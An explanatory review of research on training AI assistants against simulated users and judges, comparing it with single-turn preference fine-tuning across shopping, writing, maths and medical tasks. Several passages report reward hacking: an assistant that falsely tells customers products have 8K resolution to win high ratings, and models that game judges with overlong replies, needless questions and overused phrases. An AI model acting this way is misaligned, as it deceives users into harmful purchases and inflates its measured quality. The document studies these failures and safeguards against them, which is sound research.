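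In their main experiment, a shopping assistant could see the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, simulated the outcome and gave the ratings. The customer's utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For buying a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

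One study trained Llama-2-7B with PPO on ratings given right after the conversation. Customers were highly satisfied, but their average utility was −0.71, worse than if they had bought nothing. When one customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, a model trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two of the options had it. Training on ratings given after the outcome raised average utility to 0.18.

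Liang and colleagues also tested two tuned versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people, half of whom used each version:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants were about equally satisfied with the assistants until they learned whether the product met their requirement, so no one could have told from immediate ratings which assistant was better. The participants shopped for assigned requirements, received pre-written answers, and spent none of their own money. The experiment is still a good test of false product claims because participants had to decide whether to believe the claims.

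The method depends on keeping the simulated outcome independent of what the assistant said. If the model that simulates the outcome reads the conversation, it may treat the false claim as true and describe a happy customer watching 8K television, and the lie would then get a high rating even in hindsight. Liang and colleagues avoid this by leaving the conversation out of that model's input.

The simulated outcomes can then be somewhat inaccurate without rewarding lies. When Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself, utility was 0.12, still far above −0.71. But if one brand never breaks in the simulation and does in reality, an honest assistant will still learn to recommend that brand too often.

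Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how far ahead to look. If each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, ignoring everything after N steps changes the difference in utility between two assistants by at most

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards per step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this is 3.1 for 10 steps and 0.05 for 50. The result covers only the cut-off error and takes the simulated outcomes as accurate, whereas simulator error can grow with every step.

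Looking further ahead therefore corrects a misleading reward when the later steps introduce a fact that the assistant cannot change by talking, such as the television's resolution, the airline's record of bookings, or the purpose of a personal statement. This is why a few simulated turns can show the value of asking about the statement's purpose.

When later turns contain only reactions to the assistant's words, they add simulator error without correcting anything. A simulated user who believes a false claim at the first turn will probably still believe it at the third. In the risky-advice task of Williams and colleagues, the later turn even created the bad incentive, because the simulated user enjoyed the risky activity and then rated the assistant more highly.

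### Safeguards and the evidence for them

**Different judges for training and testing.** Suh and colleagues trained with two open models as judges and used three other models for their benchmark test. Using separate test judges can reveal that an assistant has exploited the training judges, though it doesn't prevent this. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) gives some evidence of this from a model trained to imitate people in conversation. The model learned to get higher scores from a small Qwen judge by writing very long messages, asking unnecessary clarifying questions and repeating text word for word. A reward based on length led to new exploits. All of these exploits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was not used in training.

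A test judge can share the training judge's weaknesses, so high scores from both are only limited evidence that the model is good. Several judges used together in training can also share weaknesses. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2024 that combining reward models reduces how much a tuned model exploits their errors but does not eliminate the problem.

**Penalties added during training.** Every five training steps, Baldo and colleagues had a large model, GLM 5.2, search high-scoring replies for overused habits and write a penalty for each. A smaller model checked every reply, and each penalty that applied lowered the reward by 0.5 points. In single-reply training, the final MindEval score was 3.80 with penalties and 3.37 without. GLM 5.2 was also the judge in this test, but the gap was similar when Kimi K3 judged instead (4.06 against 3.54). With penalties, the score also stayed high in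 multi-turn training. The method can only penalize habits after they become visible, so "Okay" spread just as quickly as before until a penalty covered it.

An assistant that does well with only one simulated user may be exploiting that simulator's quirks, and Suh and colleagues' tests with unfamiliar simulators can reveal this. Training with several simulators should reduce the reward for exploiting any one simulator's quirks, but it does not help with errors they all share, such as being too cooperative.

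Suh and colleagues suggest starting from a real conversation at every turn and simulating only a few turns, so simulator errors have less time to build up. They tested only a limited version, which takes the user's first message from a real conversation. Baldo and colleagues' multi-turn training, which generated at most four new replies after a stored conversation, came closer to the full proposal but still over-optimised. Short rollouts limit the simulator's errors but don't reduce the scorer's.

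**Limits on how far the assistant moves.** A small KL divergence from the reference model limits the possible damage. If conversation scores run from 0 to 1, the true average score can fall by at most √(KL/2), where KL is measured over all the assistant's replies in a conversation. At a KL of 0.02, it can fall by at most 0.1. At a KL of 2, the bound is 1, which is the whole range of scores and so rules nothing out. Useful tuning may well require a KL that large.

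An average KL can also hide a large change that affects few users. If the assistant's behaviour changes by a KL of 5 with 2% of users and not at all with the rest, the average is only 0.1. Limiting the size of each update, as Baldo and colleagues did, doesn't limit how far the model can move over many updates.

Stopping training early is a simple alternative, but it requires a separate measure of quality to show when quality has started to fall. Williams and colleagues evaluated the version with the highest training reward, because a developer would normally choose it. In the invented example, choosing the version with the highest training reward would select the assistant with a true value of 0.20.

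**Retraining the simulator on fresh human data.** Suh and colleagues propose collecting new conversations between people and the updated assistant, then retraining the simulator on them so that it stays reliable as the assistant changes. They did not test this. *MIMESIS* and Wang and colleagues don't test it either, because both keep the simulator fixed while they tune the assistant.

The closest evidence comes from retraining the reward model. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs to the roughly 30,000 they had originally used to train it. In each new pair, the rejected reply showed one of the known bad habits. An assistant trained with the new reward model over-optimised again, mostly through different habits. The reward model's accuracy on its own test set had barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, so test accuracy did not show whether the model had become harder to exploit. The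 new pairs came from automatic checks and the old reward model's scores, not from people. Fresh human data might work better, but it would bring back much of the cost that simulation was meant to avoid.

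## Does tuning against simulated users beat standard preference-based fine-tuning?

Tuning with simulated users introduces errors that single-reply training avoids and takes more computation, so it is worth doing only if the resulting assistant is clearly better. In the most direct test, by Suh and colleagues, an assistant trained on single replies to real conversation histories beat every assistant tuned with a role-playing simulator and roughly matched the one tuned with a trained simulator.

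### What a fair comparison holds fixed

In a fair comparison, both methods start from the same model and use the same scorer and algorithm, and about the same compute. Both assistants then talk to the same test users, none of whom were used to train either assistant.

A difference in any of these factors can decide the result. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, a 14-billion-parameter judge helped raise a small assistant's checklist score by 11 points, but early runs with a 3-billion-parameter judge produced almost no improvement. The algorithm matters because a method that keeps sampling fresh replies may beat DPO on stored pairs even if simulating the user adds nothing.

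The result also depends on how the assistants are tested. Scoring a single reply to a given history misses the value of a question whose benefit appears two turns later. Testing in simulated conversations can favour an assistant because it was trained with simulated users.

Earlier results fail to meet at least one of these conditions. *CollabLLM*'s study with people did not include an assistant tuned on single replies to the same tasks. REFUEL scored higher than the best DPO variant (56.6% against 53.7%), but the same model played the user in both training and testing.

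### Changing only the simulated user

Suh and colleagues started every run in their main experiment from the same assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and trained it with GRPO on scores from the same two judges. Only the source of the user's messages changed:

- The basic role-playing simulator used *CollabLLM*'s prompt and wrote every user message, including the first.
- A second role-playing simulator started from a real user's first message and wrote the rest.
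- A third also received a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user who answers a clarifying question with "just guess".
- The trained simulator learned from the users' side of 268,636 WildChat conversations, and also started from a real first message.

All four ran on the same 14-billion-parameter model. Another assistant learned without a simulated user, from single replies to real histories.

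The main automatic test was WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from WildChat users that the researchers kept out of training. The assistant receives a real conversation and writes only the next reply. Three language models that were not used as judges in training vote on whether the reply meets each of about 11 requirements written for that task. An assistant wins a comparison if its reply meets more of the requirements than the other assistant's reply.

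| Assistant tuned with | Requirements met | Win rate of the trained simulator's assistant against it | Win rate of the single-turn assistant against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 51.1% | 68.4% | 67.9% |
| Basic role-playing simulator | 53.6% | 63.9% | 63.0% |
| Role-playing, real first messages | 56.6% | 60.0% | 57.3% |
| Role-playing, real first messages and personas | 57.7% | 58.5% | 57.9% |
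| Trained simulator | 61.5% | – | 49.3% |
| Single replies to real histories | 61.0% | 50.7% | – |

The win rates have 95% margins of error of just under three points. The trained simulator produced a better assistant than any of the role-playing ones, but about half of its advantage over the basic role-playing version could be gained without training the simulator. Adding real first messages closed 3.0 points of the 7.9-point gap in requirements met, and adding personas closed another 1.1.

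The advantage also depended on the task. The assistant tuned against the trained simulator met 12.9 points more of the requirements in creative writing, and 10.2 more in editing, than the one tuned against the basic role-playing simulator, but the two did not differ significantly in maths or coding. Its replies were also more specific, clearer and more balanced than the starting model's, but its numerical accuracy and the correctness of its code did not change significantly.

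Suh and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant, and the simulators ranked in the same order. The assistant tuned against the trained simulator met 42.9% of the requirements, compared with 37.8% for the assistant tuned against the role-playing simulator with real first messages.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* later used the same test procedure and small assistant, and found a much smaller gap (40.6% against 39.8%) when a separate judge provided the rewards. Its simulators had 4 billion parameters instead of 14 billion, and its rewards averaged per-turn ratings instead of scoring the whole conversation. Either difference could explain the smaller gap, so the size of a trained simulator's advantage remains uncertain.

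### Larger simulators

Making the trained simulator larger improved the assistant. With simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the assistant met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of WildBench's requirements. Most of the gain came from the increase from 14 to 32 billion, and the assistant trained with the largest simulator beat the one trained with the 14-billion version 56.8% of the time.

Using a larger role-playing simulator helped less. With personas and the newer Qwen3 models, the assistant met 57.5% of the requirements when the simulator had 14 billion parameters and 59.2% when it had 32 billion. Suh and colleagues conclude that making role-playing simulators larger brings no significant gain. This is slightly too strong, because in the direct comparison the assistant tuned against the larger simulator won 53.3% of the time, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. That assistant still did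 worse than the one tuned against the smallest trained simulator.

Their explanation is that a stronger general model writes more fluently without becoming more like a user, while a larger model trained on real messages imitates users more closely. The trained simulators' perplexity on real users' messages only partly supports this. Perplexity fell from 4.85 to 4.22 between the two smaller simulators, then only to 4.01 with the largest, but the assistant improved most at that last step.

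### Simulated users the assistant had not met

Suh and colleagues also had each assistant talk with every simulator, including a second trained simulator that they fitted to later conversations and kept for testing. The table gives the judges' average score out of 100. Its columns leave out the assistant trained with real first messages but no personas.

| User in the test | Starting model | Basic role-playing | Role-playing with personas | Single-turn | Trained simulator |
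|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.8 | 88.7 |
| Role-playing, real first messages | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-playing with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 83.3 | 84.8 |
| Trained simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 80.9 | 82.5 |
| Second trained simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 80.9 | 82.8 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because some simulated users are easier to please than others. The assistant trained with the basic role-playing simulator is 0.2 points behind the best assistant when that simulator plays the user, but 9.6 points behind when the trained simulator does. Testing it only with the simulator it trained with would have missed this weakness.

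When the trained simulator played the user, the assistant trained against it also extended its lead from turn to turn over the assistant trained with role-playing and real first messages. The lead stayed about the same when the role-playing simulator played the user.

These results would be more useful if developers could tell in advance which simulator will produce the best assistant. Suh and colleagues replayed WildBench conversations, had each simulator write the user's next message, and compared it with the real one on nine measures. The trained simulators were closer to real users on six, including typing errors, message length and when they ended the conversation.

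Ranking the simulators by closeness in meaning, message length or correct endings gave roughly the same order as WildBench's ranking of their assistants, but ranking them by word length or capitalisation did not. With nine measures and only eight simulators, a few matches could arise by chance, and Suh and colleagues advise against relying on any single measure.

### The study with 283 people

The study recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research. Each participant chose a topic for a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement, and answered a few planning questions, such as who the audience was. Two unnamed assistants then replied side by side to each of the participant's messages. The participant picked the better reply and gave a reason, and the conversation continued from that reply for at least five turns.

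The assistant tuned with the trained simulator won 58.1% of these choices against the starting model (95% interval 54.3 to 61.8) and 57.3% against the assistant tuned with the basic role-playing simulator (53.4 to 61.1). The latter won 50.6% against the starting model (46.5 to 54.9), so its three days of training on eight GPUs produced no detectable improvement for these users.

Participants described the assistant tuned against the trained simulator as more personal and more aware of the conversation, though some found its replies too long when they wanted something short. They liked the assistant tuned against the role-playing simulator for its complete drafts, but often found its replies stiff and full of bullet points.

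This is the strongest evidence that training against realistic simulated users helps real users, since people wrote the messages and made the choices. The test covered only writing, where WildBench had also shown the largest differences, and only the basic role-playing simulator, the weakest of the three on WildBench. An assistant trained with real first messages and personas might have beaten the starting model with people too.

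The study also provides little evidence about planning ahead. Participants chose between two replies to the same history, as labellers do in standard preference-based fine-tuning, and the history mixed replies from both assistants. A question about the purpose of a personal statement could win only if participants preferred it to a draft at that moment. The preference for the assistant tuned against the trained simulator therefore shows that practice with realistic messages improved its individual replies, but not whether it also led people to better finished documents.

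### Single-turn training on real histories

The comparison most relevant to standard fine-tuning is in an appendix to the same paper. Suh and colleagues took real WildChat conversations and made one training example from each user message, with everything said before it as the history. The assistant wrote several replies to that history, and the conversation went no further. The same two judges scored the replies with the same rubric, and GRPO reinforced the better ones.

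This method has one clear advantage over simulation: every user message in training comes from a person, whereas even the best simulator here takes only the first message from a real conversation. Its disadvantages are history mismatch and a reward that scores only the reply, not the conversation that follows.

On WildBench, the single-turn assistant beat the assistants tuned against the three role-playing simulators, winning between 57.3% and 63.0% of comparisons. It tied with the assistant tuned against the trained simulator, winning 49.3% of comparisons, with a margin of 2.8 points.

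In simulated conversations, the assistant tuned against the trained simulator scored higher than the single-turn assistant with all five users, by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100. The assistant tuned against the role-playing simulator with personas scored up to one point higher than the single-turn assistant with two of the role-playing users, but 4.1 points lower with the trained simulator, which it had not been tuned against. Simulating more turns with an unrealistic user was therefore worse than not simulating them, at least when the assistant was later tested with a more realistic user.

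#### Which test favours which method

WildBench favours single-turn training, as Suh and colleagues point out. Both use a real conversation history followed by one new reply. The assistant never has to continue from its own earlier replies, so history mismatch can't lower its score. The conversation also ends before the user can answer a clarifying question, so the answer can't improve the score. If the checklist for a personal statement covers structure and detail, a draft with the wrong purpose may meet more of the requirements than a question would.

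The simulated conversations, by contrast, favour the simulator-trained assistants because they are scored as wholes, with the same method used to train those assistants. The single-turn assistant was trained with the same judges, but only on individual replies.

Each method thus did at least as well as the other on the test that suited it. The tie on WildBench favours the trained simulator, since the assistant trained with it kept up in a format it had not trained on. However, that assistant's lead in simulated conversations was small compared with the improvement from either method. With the unfamiliar trained simulator as the user, single-turn training raised the score from 61.1 to 80.9, and training with simulated conversations raised it to 82.8. Single-turn training achieved 91% of the improvement from simulated conversations without using any simulated user messages. With the other four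 users, the share was 91% to 96%.

The margins of error on these scores, only 0.2 or 0.3 points, account for the choice of test conversations but not for variation between training runs. Suh and colleagues trained one assistant per simulator at each assistant size, and a second run might score a point or two higher or lower.

The results with the 32-billion-parameter simulator are better evidence for simulation. The assistant trained with it met 64.8% of WildBench's requirements, compared with 61.0% for the single-turn assistant, even though this test favours single-turn training. The paper doesn't make this comparison, but the 3.8-point gap is about three times its standard error, which suggests that a good enough simulator can beat single-turn training. A larger judge might improve single-turn training too, so these results don't compare the best version of each method.

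#### How close this is to standard practice

The single-turn method differs from standard preference-based fine-tuning in several ways that probably help it. Throughout training, judges scored new replies from the current assistant, whereas standard fine-tuning uses a fixed set of labelled pairs. The method also used every turn of the conversation as an example.

The judges also had more information than an ordinary labeller would. Their instructions included a short summary of the user's intent, which Qwen3-32B, one of the two judge models, had written from the whole conversation. The summary is general, but it can still indicate where the conversation was heading, so the single-turn assistant may have gained through its judges some of the foresight that simulation is supposed to provide.

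The experiment can't show whether DPO on human preference pairs would do better or worse than this method. It might do better if people judge replies more accurately than the two judge models.

The study with people also didn't include the single-turn assistant, so nobody knows whether people would prefer it to the trained simulator's assistant. If the true win rate were 52%, a study of the same design would need roughly 700 participants for that comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The actual study had about 94 participants per comparison.

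### Document editing and mathematics

Wang and colleagues, whose bounds describe how errors can build up over a conversation, also compared training methods while holding most conditions constant. They trained Gemma-3-4B-IT with GRPO in three ways: on fixed conversation histories, with a role-playing simulator, and with a simulator trained to imitate users, which they call calibrated. The reward depended only on the final result, scored by BLEU for edited documents and by correctness for maths problems. They also re-ran *CollabLLM*'s method, with offline DPO, on the same starting model.

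The scores below are averages over three runs, with standard deviations, on 200 tasks of each kind:

| Training | Editing: BLEU | Editing: thousands of tokens | Maths: % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 ± 1.5 | 2.47 | 82.3 ± 0.6 |
| *CollabLLM* re-run | 33.1 ± 0.4 | 2.38 | 82.3 ± 1.9 |
| Fixed histories | 33.8 ± 1.8 | 3.09 | 85.0 ± 0.0 |
| Uncalibrated simulator | 26.1 ± 1.2 | 4.00 | 89.3 ± 3.4 |
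| Calibrated simulator | 34.6 ± 1.0 | 2.27 | 91.5 ± 1.3 |

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training in live conversations did not always beat training on fixed histories, although they conclude that it consistently does. Live training with the uncalibrated simulator improved maths but left editing much worse than with no training. It scored 57.7 on the paper's average of the two tasks, below the 59.4 for fixed histories.

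Tuning against the calibrated simulator did better than tuning on fixed histories on both tasks, but the advantage was clear only in maths, where the model solved 13 more problems out of 200. In editing, the difference of 0.8 BLEU was smaller than the variation between runs, and the main benefit was shorter conversations, which averaged 2,270 tokens instead of 3,090.

Calibrating the simulator helped mostly in editing, where it raised BLEU by 8.5 points. In maths it added 2.2 points, less than the variation between runs with the uncalibrated simulator. This agrees with the WildBench results by category, where a more realistic simulator helped with writing and editing but made no significant difference in maths. When an answer is either right or wrong, the reward depends less on how the simulated user reacts.

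According to the paper's appendix, the calibrated simulator was trained on conversations in which a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, played the user, although the paper describes this data as human interactions. There were 1,860 of these conversations for maths and 16,028 for editing. Qwen3-235B also played the user in the final test, so the simulator was calibrated to the test user rather than to real people. The assistant trained with it therefore got practice for that user that the assistant trained with the uncalibrated simulator did not. The fixed histories also came from conversations with Qwen3-235B, so they offered some of the same advantage.

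The maths results also leave the cause of the improvement unclear. Wang and colleagues argue that live conversations teach an assistant to recover from its own mistakes. But when they examined 29 problems that the starting model failed and the tuned assistant solved, they attributed 62% to solving the problem more directly, 24% to reading the expression correctly the first time, and 14% to a better algebraic method. An assistant could learn all three without a simulated student.

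Re-running *CollabLLM*'s offline recipe on a newer model barely changed that model. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that an assistant must train on its own conversations, but the re-run also used a different reward and DPO instead of GRPO, so it doesn't show which part of the recipe was at fault.

### Simulated patients and real clinicians

Medical consultations should suit simulation well, because a doctor has to ask for most of the information that a diagnosis depends on. In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on consultations of up to 60 messages with simulated patients, which also ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash.

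Each patient had a detailed medical record and rules about what to reveal. One woman with swollen lips, for instance, said only that she took "a blood pressure pill" unless the doctor asked which one. The pill was lisinopril, which had caused the swelling. If the doctor asked several questions at once, the patient answered only the first.

After each consultation, Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the diagnosis, treatment plan, notes and conversation with the correct answers for that case. The reward combined 26 ratings, with the most weight on the treatment plan, minus penalties for dangerous mistakes and for conversations longer than 30 turns. GRPO then reinforced the consultations with higher rewards. Without the length penalty, the assistant tended to work through every possible symptom instead of following up the likely ones.

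In the main human evaluation, clinicians wrote new cases, simulated patients acted them out, and board-certified physicians compared pairs of finished consultations without knowing which model had produced each one. They preferred the tuned model overall in 87.6% of 97 cases and the other model in 10.3%. The tuned model's largest advantage was in gathering complete information, where it won 90.7% of the time.

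The other model was Gemini 3.5 Flash before this training. Both versions used the same system of prompts and tools, which engineers had tuned for the untrained version, so the comparison isolates the effect of the training well. It does not compare tuning against simulated users with another tuning method. Liévin and colleagues argue that training on individual turns cannot teach an assistant when to stop asking questions and start diagnosing, but they did not train a model that way to test this.

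Another of their tests gives some idea of how much better questioning contributed. In CRAFT-MD, a model diagnoses the same cases either from a complete written description or by questioning a simulated patient:

| How the model received the case | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Complete description | 81.3% | 84.5% |
| Questioning a simulated patient | 58.1% | 62.8% |

Before training, the model scored 23.2 points lower when it had to ask for the information than when it was given it. After training, the gap was 21.7 points, so most of the 4.7-point improvement in the conversations also appeared without a conversation. The physicians noticed that the tuned model asked more complete questions, but in this test the extra questions brought only a small gain in correct diagnoses, well within the margin of error.

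The large preference among physicians may reflect how much more information this simulation had than the basic role-playing simulator that failed in the study with 283 people. That simulator had only a general instruction to act like a user. Here, the simulated patients had records that specified what they knew and instructions that specified what they would withhold, and the scorer had the correct diagnosis for every case. However, the physicians only read the consultations, and a real patient might tire of the questions. Oncologists who reviewed other cases warned that the tuned model often asked several questions at once, which could overwhelm someone worried about cancer.

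### Data, cost and typical failures

Training a simulator requires the same kind of conversation logs as single-turn training on real histories, so a developer who can build a simulator could also use the simpler single-turn method. In the experiments of Suh and colleagues, training the simulator took about 120 GPU-hours at 14 billion parameters and 260 at 32 billion. Training each assistant then took about 600 more GPU-hours. Half of the GPUs in those runs ran the judges, which single-turn training with judges also needs, so leaving out the simulated user would save less than half of the hardware.

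Role-playing simulators need no logs, which makes them attractive for new kinds of task. The table compares both kinds of simulation with standard preference-based fine-tuning, for which the single-turn experiments are the closest available evidence.

| | Standard preference-based fine-tuning | Tuning against simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Stored conversations, and people's or models' judgements of competing replies | First messages or hidden goals, and a way to score conversations; for a trained simulator, also a large log of real users' messages |
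| Main cost | Collecting judgements; no conversations to generate | Generating and scoring whole conversations, about 100,000 per run for Suh and colleagues |
| Where it gains most | Replies to a history that already contains what the assistant needs to know | With a trained simulator, writing and editing over several turns; with detailed role-playing, tasks where the user holds specific facts and the result has a correct answer |
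| Typical failure | Answering too early, and coping poorly with conversations that its own replies have sent wrong | Learning what pleases one simulated user or judge, so that the improvement shrinks or disappears with other users |
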